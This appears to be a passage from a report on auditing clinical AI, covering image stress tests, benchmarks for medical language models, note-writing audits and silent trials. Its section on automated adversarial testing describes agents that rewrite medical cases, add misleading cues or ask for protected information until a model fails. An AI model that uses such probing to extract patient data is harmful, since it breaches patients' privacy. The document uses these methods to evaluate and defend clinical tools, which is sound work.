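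Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, reduce the curve to a single number by averaging the AUROC over *L* evenly spaced levels of severity:

robustness index = (1/*L*) × Σ AUROC(severity level)

An average can hide a sudden failure. A model with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 has the same index, 0.87, as one whose AUROC declines steadily from 0.91 to 0.83. The first model is better if the highest severity never occurs at the hospital, but much worse if it occurs often.

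Within each level, their software also searches for the version of the alteration that harms the model most. Across twelve pathology models, the index was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, which is close to chance. It was 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation and cropping. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary change of scanner would probably do less damage.

### Corruption catalogues

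Auditors can take some alterations from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a catalogue of image corruptions for 12 public datasets and nine types of medical imaging, with five levels of severity for each corruption. *MedMNIST-C* matches the corruptions to the images, with air bubbles for pathology slides and dark corners for dermatoscope photographs. Chest X-rays get noise, blur, compression, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast.

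They tested five standard neural networks. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average share of cases a network gets right in each class:

| Network | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

DenseNet121 was slightly ahead of ViT-B/16 on the original images and almost 13 points behind on the corrupted ones.

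A public catalogue of image corruptions also lets developers train their models on the same corruptions auditors use for testing. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained another network on their corruptions, its AUROC on corrupted images rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. When they tested it only on types of corruption left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points. An auditor should therefore ask the vendor which corruptions it used in training, and include some others in the test.

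*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young et al., 2021) found that simple changes, such as rotating the photograph, caused melanoma models to misclassify 6.5% to 22% of skin lesions, depending on the dataset. Predictions also differed between repeat photographs taken in the same setting.

Newer catalogues of image corruptions use more detailed images. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents one with seven corruptions at five severities. But changing pixels cannot reproduce everything that happens in an X-ray room. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026), a stress test of a wrist-fracture model, found the model vulnerable to blur but did not test patient movement, partly hidden bones or different views.

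### Editing one feature of an image

Image generators can now change one feature of an X-ray and leave the rest almost untouched. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained one on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user marks an area to change and an area to keep.

Researchers used image editing to test whether collapsed-lung detectors rely on the presence of a chest drain as a shortcut. They took films showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, then edited out the collapse and kept the drain. This gave them 628 test films, whereas the real test set had only 16 with a drain and no collapse. One detector was right on 93.3% of the real test set but only 17.9% of the edited films. Since none of the edited films showed a collapse, the detector raised a false alarm on the other 82%.

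The editing itself might have caused the detector to fail. To check, the researchers tested a second detector trained to outline both collapses and drains. It scored 93.7% on the real films and 81.7% on the edited ones, so editing flaws probably explain little of the first detector's failure.

The method requires outlines of the collapse and the drain on every film. For this test, a hospital might do better to look for real films of patients who still have a drain after their lung has re-expanded.

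### Whether simulated changes predict real ones

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared simulated equipment changes with real ones in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generator to redraw a chest X-ray from one manufacturer's machine as if it came from another's. They also trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on films from one manufacturer, either Philips or IDC. They then compared how the classifiers' performance changed on redrawn films, on films with ordinary alterations such as blur, and on real films from the other manufacturer. The real films matched the originals in patients' ages and the share with pneumonia.

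They repeated the comparison for patients' sex, for sex and manufacturer together, and for mammography machines. The table shows how closely the simulated changes in performance correlated with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

| What changed | Redrawn images | Best ordinary alteration |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray manufacturer | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Patient's sex | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 |
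| Mammography machine | 0.69 | Lower |

Tests with ordinary alterations underestimated the drop on Philips films and missed an improvement on IDC films. The comparison may be a little unfair to these tests, because the researchers applied each alteration at one fixed strength.

The redrawn images were less useful for choosing between models. For X-ray manufacturers, the rank correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.49. A method that correctly predicted a drop for one manufacturer and an improvement for the other, but ordered the models at random within each, would score about 0.53. In mammography, the redrawn images usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size. For one GE machine, their average error was 0.031 in AUROC, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple brightness adjustment.

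The generator also needs images from the new machine, though not their diagnoses, so it can't simulate a machine that nobody has used yet. Stammel and colleagues varied at most two characteristics within a single dataset. Moving to a new hospital is a harder test because machines, patients and record-keeping all change at once.

Studies of everyday photographs disagree about how well artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, predict a model's response to natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models often respond differently to the two. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that carefully selected sets of corruptions predict robustness to natural changes better than the standard sets. But *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*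 (2025) reports a very strong correlation between average performance on standard corruptions and performance on real driving scenes in bad conditions. Blur and noise probably resemble fog and darkness more than they resemble the effects of a different make of X-ray machine.

A stress test is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at forecasting sensitivity on a new machine. Once the machine arrives, the hospital can run the detector on the machine's first few hundred films and compare the share it flags with the usual share. This comparison doesn't require diagnoses, and Kelly and colleagues noticed their problem mainly through the recall rate.

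### Flip rates for models that read records

For models that read patient records, the auditor can change how the record expresses a fact without changing the fact. RISED, the set of tests from Bellibatlu and colleagues, does this as part of a free Python package. Its name comes from its five dimensions:

| Dimension | Main measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that flip when the same facts are encoded differently | Below 5% |
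| Inclusivity | AUROC gap between the best and worst patient groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that flip when the threshold moves | At most 10% |
| Equity | Rank correlation between scores and a measure of clinical need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to score the whole test set | At most 500 milliseconds |

"Sensitivity" here means sensitivity to the threshold, not the true positive rate. Each dimension has a second test. For inclusivity, for example, predicted risks must be well calibrated in every group.

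Let *D*(*x*, *t*) be 1 if the model flags record *x* at threshold *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. For *n* patients, the two flip rates are:

encoding flip rate = (1/*n*) × Σ |*D*(*x*, *t*) − *D*(*x′*, *t*)|

threshold flip rate = (1/*n*) × Σ |*D*(*x*, *t*₀) − *D*(*x*, *t*)|

Here *x′* is the same record encoded differently, for example with blood glucose in other units, and *t*₀ is the reference threshold. The reliability score is the average encoding flip rate over all the alterations tested. RISED also tries 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and reports the highest flip rate.

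To get a 95% confidence interval, the software redraws the test patients at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. It then corrects the interval for bias and skew. A model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is inconclusive and the auditor needs more patients. The software also corrects for running eight tests at once, which makes false verdicts less likely. The equity result is only advisory because it depends heavily on how the auditor measures need.

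Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to a model that predicts readmission, using 99,492 records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.636. They tested it on 19,899 of the records:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding flips | 0.0004 | 0.0002–0.0006 | Pass |
| AUROC gap | 0.262 | 0.110–0.346 | Fail |
| Threshold flips | 49.1% | 48.5–49.8% | Fail |
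| Correlation with need | 0.149 or 0.762 | 0.136–0.164 or 0.756–0.768 | Advisory |
| Scoring time | 6.6 milliseconds | | Pass |

The AUROC gap is the most worrying result because the model ranked patients in some groups little better than chance. Comparing the best and worst of many groups exaggerates the gap, and the interval is too narrow because some patients appear more than once. Even so, the lower end of the interval is twice the limit.

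The two flip rates are limited evidence of the model's stability. The reference threshold was 0.50, and the model's reported error suggests that only about 11% of patients were readmitted. With so few readmissions, a model this weak would rarely predict a risk near 50%, so few decisions could flip. The test also used random noise and small changes to patients' ages rather than real changes of code or unit. Bellibatlu and colleagues tell users to build alterations that match their own records.

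The 49.1% flip rate comes from the most extreme comparison in the range. The flip rate can only grow as the threshold moves away from 0.50, so the maximum always comes at 0.10 or 0.90. Here, about half the patients almost certainly had predicted risks between 10% and 50%, which is unsurprising when 11% are readmitted. No hospital would be choosing between flagging half its patients and flagging almost none. A useless model that gave every patient a 5% risk would still have no flips of either kind and no AUROC gap.

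### Whether the default limits fit the detector

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe RISED's limits as starting values that users should adjust. They chose 5% for encoding flips because it is a common error tolerance, and 0.05 for the AUROC gap because it reflects "the spirit of" the FDA's expectations. The 0.70 limit comes from a convention about what counts as a strong correlation, and the 500-millisecond limit comes from how quickly a screen should refresh. For threshold flips, they simply consider a change in more than 10% of decisions substantial. They did not derive any of these limits from harm to patients.

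The 5% limit on changed decisions is too loose for the collapsed-lung detector. The detector correctly flags 720 films a year, only 1.8% of the hospital's 40,000. With a new X-ray machine, it could miss all 720 and still pass, as long as few other decisions changed. The auditor should therefore count changed decisions separately among films that show a collapsed lung.

The 10% limit has a similar problem. Suppose the hospital finds seven flags a day too many and considers a higher threshold. On its local test set, this lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% and raises specificity from 95% to 98%. The last two rows give the net benefit, where *w* is again the relative harm of a false alarm:

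| Over a year | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 720 | 640 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 784 |
| Flags per day | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 45% |
| Net benefit if *w* = 0.05 | 622 | 601 |
| Net benefit if *w* = 0.5 | −260 | 248 |

Raising the threshold flips 1,256 decisions, or 3.1% of films, which is well within the limit, but it doubles the number of missed collapses. If a flag only moves a film up the reading list (*w* = 0.05), the hospital should keep the current threshold. If a flag pages a surgeon (*w* = 0.5), the detector does more harm than good at the current threshold but is useful at the higher one. The two thresholds are equally good when *w* is about 0.07.

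The hospital would need a separate table for each X-ray machine, because the higher threshold would miss more than 160 collapses on a machine that produces lower scores.

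## Auditing language models used in clinical work

The collapsed-lung detector gives each film a score, so an auditor can compare its flags with a panel's labels. Language models produce text instead. Clinicians use them to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise patient records and answer medical questions.

Two good notes on the same consultation may share almost no sentences, so an auditor can't check a draft by matching it against a single correct answer. Someone has to read the draft and judge whether it is accurate and complete. A serious error may be a single wrong word, such as "left" for "right", or an omitted allergy.

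A model's output also depends on how people phrase the input. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares the advice that models and physicians give on how urgently patients need care. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly ahead of the physicians' 90.5%. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a more colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 4 points.

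Newer models have the same weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) rewords general multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell by up to 6.5 points, depending on the kind of change, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost more.

A vendor can also replace a model without renaming it. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models under their existing names, while keeping the July versions in some of its products. A hospital that had tested "GPT-5.6" in July would have needed to ask which version it was now getting.

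### Benchmarks closer to clinical work

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, has been the usual test of medical language models. The best models get about 99% of the questions right, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that such an evaluation "doesn't tell us anything about what matters".

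Shah's team built MedHELM to test models on everyday clinical tasks. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from writing discharge notes to choosing billing codes. The version in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) has 37 benchmarks. Fourteen of them are private, partly to keep them out of models' training data. The table shows how nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored, where 1 is the maximum:

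| Type of task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

When a question has one right answer, MedHELM checks for an exact match. For open-ended tasks such as writing notes, a "jury" of three language models rates each output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and MedHELM averages the nine ratings. A note that all three models rated 2 for accuracy and 5 for the other two qualities would average 4 out of 5. A score of 0.85 for notes therefore doesn't mean that 85% of them were safe to use, and a hospital should look at the accuracy ratings separately.

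The MedHELM leaderboard has since added newer models. On 5 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open (2026), GPT-5 was first with a mean win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, so it can't show whether even the top model is good enough.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how language models respond in health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. A criterion might require the reply to tell the patient to go to an emergency department. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 grades the replies. In OpenAI's 2025 results, o3 scored 59.8% and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. OpenAI now also uses a successor, HealthBench Professional.

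HealthBench scores have risen quickly. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinicians' questions. The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Darwin Research reports HealthBench scores of 88.0 for GPT, 79.3 for Gemini, 77.0 for Claude, 62.6 for OpenEvidence and 61.3 for UpToDate. The NYU team probably used only a sample of the conversations, so these scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

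On 100 real questions from physicians, the gap was smaller. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4, and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24. One possible reason is that HealthBench, as Bedi, Cui and colleagues argue, favours long, cautious answers. They also object that the benchmark has the model answer like an advice line, unable to ask a follow-up question and with no clinician checking the reply.

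Another benchmark, BRIDGE, uses text from patient records, case reports and consultations. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models scored about 92 on medical exams, while the best score on BRIDGE was 44.8. Its public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gap may be smaller for the newest models. Some tasks involve writing summaries, which rarely match a reference text closely, so a score of 44.8 doesn't mean the best model was wrong more than half the time.

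### Whether automated graders agree with clinicians

MedHELM and HealthBench use language models as graders because clinicians don't have time to read thousands of outputs. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' grading of HealthBench replies about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

MedHELM's researchers asked 20 clinicians to rate 56 outputs, each rated by at least two of them. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The last column shows a much cruder method, which counts the words an output shares with a reference text:

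| Outputs | Number | Jury and clinicians | Clinicians with each other | Word overlap and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 31 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Answers to patients' questions | 25 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues conclude from the combined figures that the jury can stand in for clinicians. That seems too generous for notes, where the jury's scores matched clinicians' scores less closely than clinicians' scores matched each other, and less closely than the word count did. But there were only 31 notes, and the 95% interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians, 0.31, runs from 0 to 0.67, so the result doesn't show that the jury is bad at grading notes either.

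The comparison also favours the jury. The researchers compared its ratings with the average of several clinicians' ratings, which is steadier than one person's, but they compared clinicians with each other in pairs. They also adjusted for how harsh each rater was, so a jury that graded every note too generously would not have scored lower, although a hospital would care a great deal about that error.

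### When good scores do not carry over

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 MedQA questions and replaced only the correct option with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice. All six models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, did worse on the changed questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3.

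The researchers suggest that the models were partly recognising familiar answers. But "none of the other answers" may also be harder for doctors, whom the study didn't test. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that work through a problem before answering, lost the least accuracy. Most leading models now work this way.

A model can also be able to produce the right answer and still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

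When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group, and were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and users often left it out of their final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked important information. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

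MedQA scores did not predict these failures. A model could score over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly, so simulation is a poor substitute for testing a patient-facing chatbot on patients.

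ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, also made dangerous mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its 960 replies to 60 clinician-written cases, each presented in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives played down the symptoms in a borderline case, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

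*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries. The share of high-risk replies rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in every country. People may have asked the newer models riskier questions, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the models became less safe.

Better design can help users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an online trial offered to 5,960 US adults. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions of a structured agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the structured agents' conversations as more comprehensive and similarly safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. Step-by-step guidance may prompt people to give the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out, though feeling prepared is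 a weaker result than making the right decision.

### Automated adversarial testing

A fixed set of altered questions goes out of date once developers train on it. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that avoids this, DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), in which language-model agents write new variants on every run. An agent reads the model's answer to a case and chooses a change that might make the model fail, such as adding distracting details or a misleading suggestion. If the model does not fail, the agent tries another change, for up to five rounds in the exam-question test.

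They tested 15 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 or earlier, and added o3-mini for the exam questions:

| Area | Cases | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, exam questions | 100 per model | A correct answer becomes wrong | 94% |
| Robustness, HealthBench | 192 | A reply stops meeting a physician's criterion | 76% |
| Privacy | 81 | The model discloses protected information or helps someone do so | 86% for direct requests, 91% after disguised ones |
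| Bias | 415 | Advice changes although the illness hasn't | 81% after an added sentence that invites biased reasoning; about 24% after a change of identity, language or emotional tone |
| Hallucination | 131 | The reply contains a false, unsupported or unsafe statement | 63% for proprietary models, 73% for open ones |

The median MedQA score was 86% on the original questions and 80% when the instructions allowed more than one correct option. A model that got 80% right and then lost 94% of those answers would be left with about 5%. The most robust model, o4-mini, lost 69%.

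The 94% is closer to a worst case than to an everyday error rate, because one wrong answer in any round counts as a failure. If each round had an independent 50% chance of causing an error, 97% of questions would fail within five rounds. The hallucination rate is also hard to generalise, because Pan and colleagues measured it only on prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail. For that test, they left the prompts unchanged and used agents only to check the replies.

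Some changes are also unlikely in practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, notes problems such as intentional misrepresentation and violations of normal workflow. A hospital running these tests should have a clinician discard unrealistic variants. It should also run the unchanged cases several times, because a model may give different advice on the same case.

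### Auditing a note-writing tool

Suppose that the hypothetical hospital wants a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A clinician will check and sign each draft. The audit could go like this:

1. **Sample encounters.** With patients' consent, the hospital records 300 consultations, chosen at random across clinics and doctors. It keeps the tool's original drafts, because a doctor's edits would hide the errors. It also collects a separate set of difficult cases, such as consultations with an interpreter or several people talking at once.
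2. **Define the errors.** An omission is something said in the consultation that the next clinician would need but the note lacks. A fabrication is a statement that neither the recording nor the patient's record supports, such as an examination that never took place. A distortion changes a fact, such as a dose. Pan and colleagues put all three in one of their seven categories of error, but separate counts are more useful here because people find omissions harder to notice. For each recording, a clinician should list what the note must contain before seeing the draft.
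3. **Rate the harm.** The hospital could reuse the four-point severity scale from its failure modes and effects analysis. The graders assume that the doctor signs the draft unchanged, since a busy doctor might.
4. **Have two clinicians grade each note.** They work separately, with the recording, and a third settles disagreements.
5. **Check an automated grader against them.** A language model from another vendor grades the same notes, and the auditor compares its findings with the clinicians' final decisions.
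6. **Repeat after each update.** The hospital runs the stored recordings through the new version. Its contract should require notice of every change to the underlying model, including changes made by the vendor's own supplier.

For step 4, the share of notes on which the clinicians agree can be misleading. Suppose that each finds a serious error in 6 of the 300 notes but they agree on only 3 of those. They still agree on 98% of notes, because nearly all the notes have no serious error. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

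kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.49. The clinicians should discuss the disputed notes and tighten the definitions before grading the rest.

In step 5, the auditor needs to know what share of serious errors the automated grader catches, but 300 notes may contain too few serious errors to estimate this. Clinicians can plant errors in copies of good notes, for example by deleting an allergy or changing a dose. If the grader catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval is 83% to 94%, though real errors may be harder to catch.

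Suppose that the grader catches 90% of notes with serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of notes have a serious error, it would flag about 59 notes in every 1,000, and only 9 of those flags would be correct. That is still useful for screening, because clinicians could find nine of the ten bad notes by reading 59. But taking the flags at face value would put the error rate at 5.9%. The auditor can correct for this:

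true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives about 1%, which is the correct rate. Pan and colleagues used the same correction for their hallucination detector, which was right on 82% of its test cases. However, when errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4%, the same 59 flags would imply an error rate of 2.2%. The automated grader is therefore better for choosing which notes to read than for measuring the error rate.

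### What zero serious errors in 300 notes establishes

If the clinicians find no serious errors in the 300 notes, the true rate could still be above zero. When a share *r* of notes have a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* notes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean sample is:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of about 1% for 300 notes. The Wilson formula from the earlier sample-size calculation gives 1.3%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of a higher rate instead of 5%.

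If the hospital writes 200,000 notes a year, the limits would be:

| Notes with no serious errors | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

One serious error in 300 notes would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, finding none in 300 notes puts the limit at 1.25%. And the rule assumes that the notes are independent. One doctor's accent or microphone could cause the same error repeatedly, so 300 notes from three doctors would be weaker evidence than 300 notes from a hundred doctors.

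A second sample without serious errors after an update doesn't show that the tool is as safe as before. If the update raised the rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 0.5%, the next 300 notes would still have a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor should also compare the old and new versions' drafts of the same consultations, and read most closely where a diagnosis, drug, dose or allergy has changed.

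## Running the model silently and deciding whether to deploy it

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' films, but the staff treating those patients don't see its outputs. The trial checks whether every film reaches the model promptly and in the right form, which tests on stored cases do not check.

Stored data are tidier than live data. By the time an auditor takes a film from the archive, someone may have corrected the patient's details, removed a duplicate or added a view that arrived late. The difference can be larger for models that read patient records. A record may date a blood result to 8:00, when a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it at 9:30. In a test on stored data, the model would seem to use the result an hour and a half before anyone had it.

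For the collapsed-lung detector, a silent trial might reveal problems like these:

- **Missing inputs.** One X-ray room sends its films without the label that gives the patient's position, so the detector rejects them.
- **Wrong routing.** Abdominal films reach the detector, or chest films from a new room don't.
- **Delays.** The detector took 20 seconds per film in the vendor's demonstration but falls 40 minutes behind on Monday mornings.
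- **Live case mix.** The local test set came from last year's films, and the hospital has since opened a chest surgery ward, where collapsed lungs and drains are common.

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care assesses AI tools. In a silent trial, Stanford checks whether the live inputs and outputs match what it expected from tests on stored data, and whether either changes during the trial. This comparison can catch a serious problem before it affects patients, as it did with the AI's high recall rate in Kelly and colleagues' London mammography study.

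The hospital also needs a rule for cases where the hidden model seems to be right and the clinicians wrong. If the detector flags a film and the radiologist's report doesn't mention a collapse, keeping the flag hidden for weeks could leave a patient untreated. A radiologist outside the treating team could review every such disagreement within a day. There would be five or six a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

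### How long the trial should run

The hypothetical hospital takes about 110 chest films a day, and about 2.2 of them show a collapsed lung. Collecting 100 positives would therefore take roughly 46 days. Some checks take much less time and others far more:

| Question | What the hospital needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do films from every room arrive? | Daily counts from each room | A few days |
| Does the detector flag the expected share? | About 770 films, with 38 to 65 flags if all is well | A week |
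| What is its sensitivity, to within about 6 points? | 100 collapsed lungs | 46 days |
| What is its sensitivity on a machine that takes a tenth of the films? | 100 collapsed lungs from that machine | 15 months |

The 46 days is a minimum. If each patient with a collapsed lung has two positive films on average, reaching 100 patients would take three months. A panel still has to establish which films are positive, as it did for the local test set. A trial in June and July would also include few of the winter's pneumonia patients. But a longer trial also delays any benefit to patients from a good detector, because its flags are hidden during the trial.

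### The UCSF validation system

A silent trial requires a way to copy live images to the model and keep its results out of the patient's record. Hawkins, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*, describe a system that does this at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It works as follows:

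1. Each scanner sends its images to a router, which reads the labels attached to them. The router forwards an image to the hip-fracture model if it is an X-ray, its description is "PELVIS" and it came from one of the pilot machines. The hospital's own image archive receives its copy as usual.
2. A server selects the images the model needs, prepares them and runs the model.
3. The server stores the result in a separate database, along with the model's name and version.
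4. A clinician taking part in the study clicks a button in the usual image viewer to see the result and fill in a feedback form.

The routing rule is a likely weak point. If a software update changed "PELVIS" to "PELVIS AP", the router could stop forwarding films without anyone seeing an error message. This is the same kind of failure as the lost films in the detector's failure modes and effects analysis.

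UCSF tried three models. The hip-fracture model processed 200 exams from one emergency department machine in 13 weeks. Each exam took less than a minute to transfer and about 20 seconds to analyse. The second model, which measures brain tumours on MRI scans, took 2.9 minutes on average, within the 10 minutes radiologists had asked for. A UCSF committee later supported its routine use. The third model outlines the lobes of the liver for transplant planning. Clinicians compared its outlines with those of an expert and a novice without knowing the source of each.

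Hawkins and colleagues warn that clinical data differ from research data in ways that developers don't foresee. They had to modify the standard software so that one oddly formatted image series would not stop it from converting the rest of an exam.

The UCSF studies were not strictly silent, since participating clinicians could open the results. This made opinions easy to collect but let the model influence what clinicians saw in the image. A hospital that wants to measure accuracy should have readers record their own answer before seeing the model's. It would also need more than the 200 hip exams in the study. Even if one in five of those exams showed a fracture, the 95% interval around an observed sensitivity of 0.90 would run from 0.77 to 0.96.

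### When staff cannot act on a flag

Because nobody acts on the output, a silent trial can't show whether patients would get treated sooner, or whether radiologists would come to ignore the flags or skim films that have none. But it also means the alerts can't distort the measurement of the model's accuracy, as they can after the model goes live. If a live sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, a patient who would have developed sepsis may not, and the alert then looks like a false alarm.

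The hospital can still use the trial to estimate the most the detector could achieve. Suppose it correctly flagged 90 collapsed lungs in 46 days, but radiologists opened 60 of those films within 15 minutes anyway. The detector could have made a difference to at most 30 films, or about 240 a year instead of 720. If all 30 arrived after midnight, when no radiologist is on duty, moving them to the top of the reading list would not have helped those patients.

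Limited staff time can even make a less sensitive setting more useful. Suppose that each flag asks an on-call radiologist for an immediate reading, and that this radiologist has time for four a day. Flags arrive at random, the radiologist takes them in order, and the rest go back to the ordinary list. The two columns use the current and higher thresholds from the stress test:

| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
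|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged in a year | 720 | 640 |
| Flags per day | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Immediate readings per day | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Collapsed lungs read immediately in a year | 383 | 521 |

The higher threshold misses more collapses but wastes less of the radiologist's time, so more patients get an immediate reading. At the higher threshold, readings average 3.2 a day instead of 3.9 because some days bring more than four flags and others hardly any.

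### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford Health Care estimates effects like these before it connects a model to its systems. Its data science team, which includes Nigam Shah of MedHELM, assesses whether each proposed tool is a "fair, useful and reliable AI model" (FURM). Clinicians, researchers and vendors can request a tool. A team coordinator runs the process, and specialists such as clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators lead its separate parts.

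The assessment has three stages:

- **What and why.** The team defines the problem, looks for alternatives to AI and draws a diagram of the workflow. It then estimates the tool's usefulness and finances and looks for ethical problems. The model need not exist yet.
- **How.** The team decides how to test the model on Stanford's historical data, how to connect it to the hospital's systems and how to train staff. It also finds a clinical champion, someone to control the budget and someone to look after the software.
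- **Impact.** The team plans a silent trial, then a "loud" one in which staff act on the output, possibly with some patients or staff assigned at random. It also plans how to monitor the tool and when to update or retire it.

The team estimates usefulness with a simulation program called APLUS, which combines the model's accuracy with the number of patients that staff can handle and the value of each possible outcome. That value might be measured in minutes of waiting in the emergency department for a heart attack detector, or in days spent in hospital over the next six months for a readmission model. The financial projection compares the cost of care with and without the tool, including the staff needed to act on its output.

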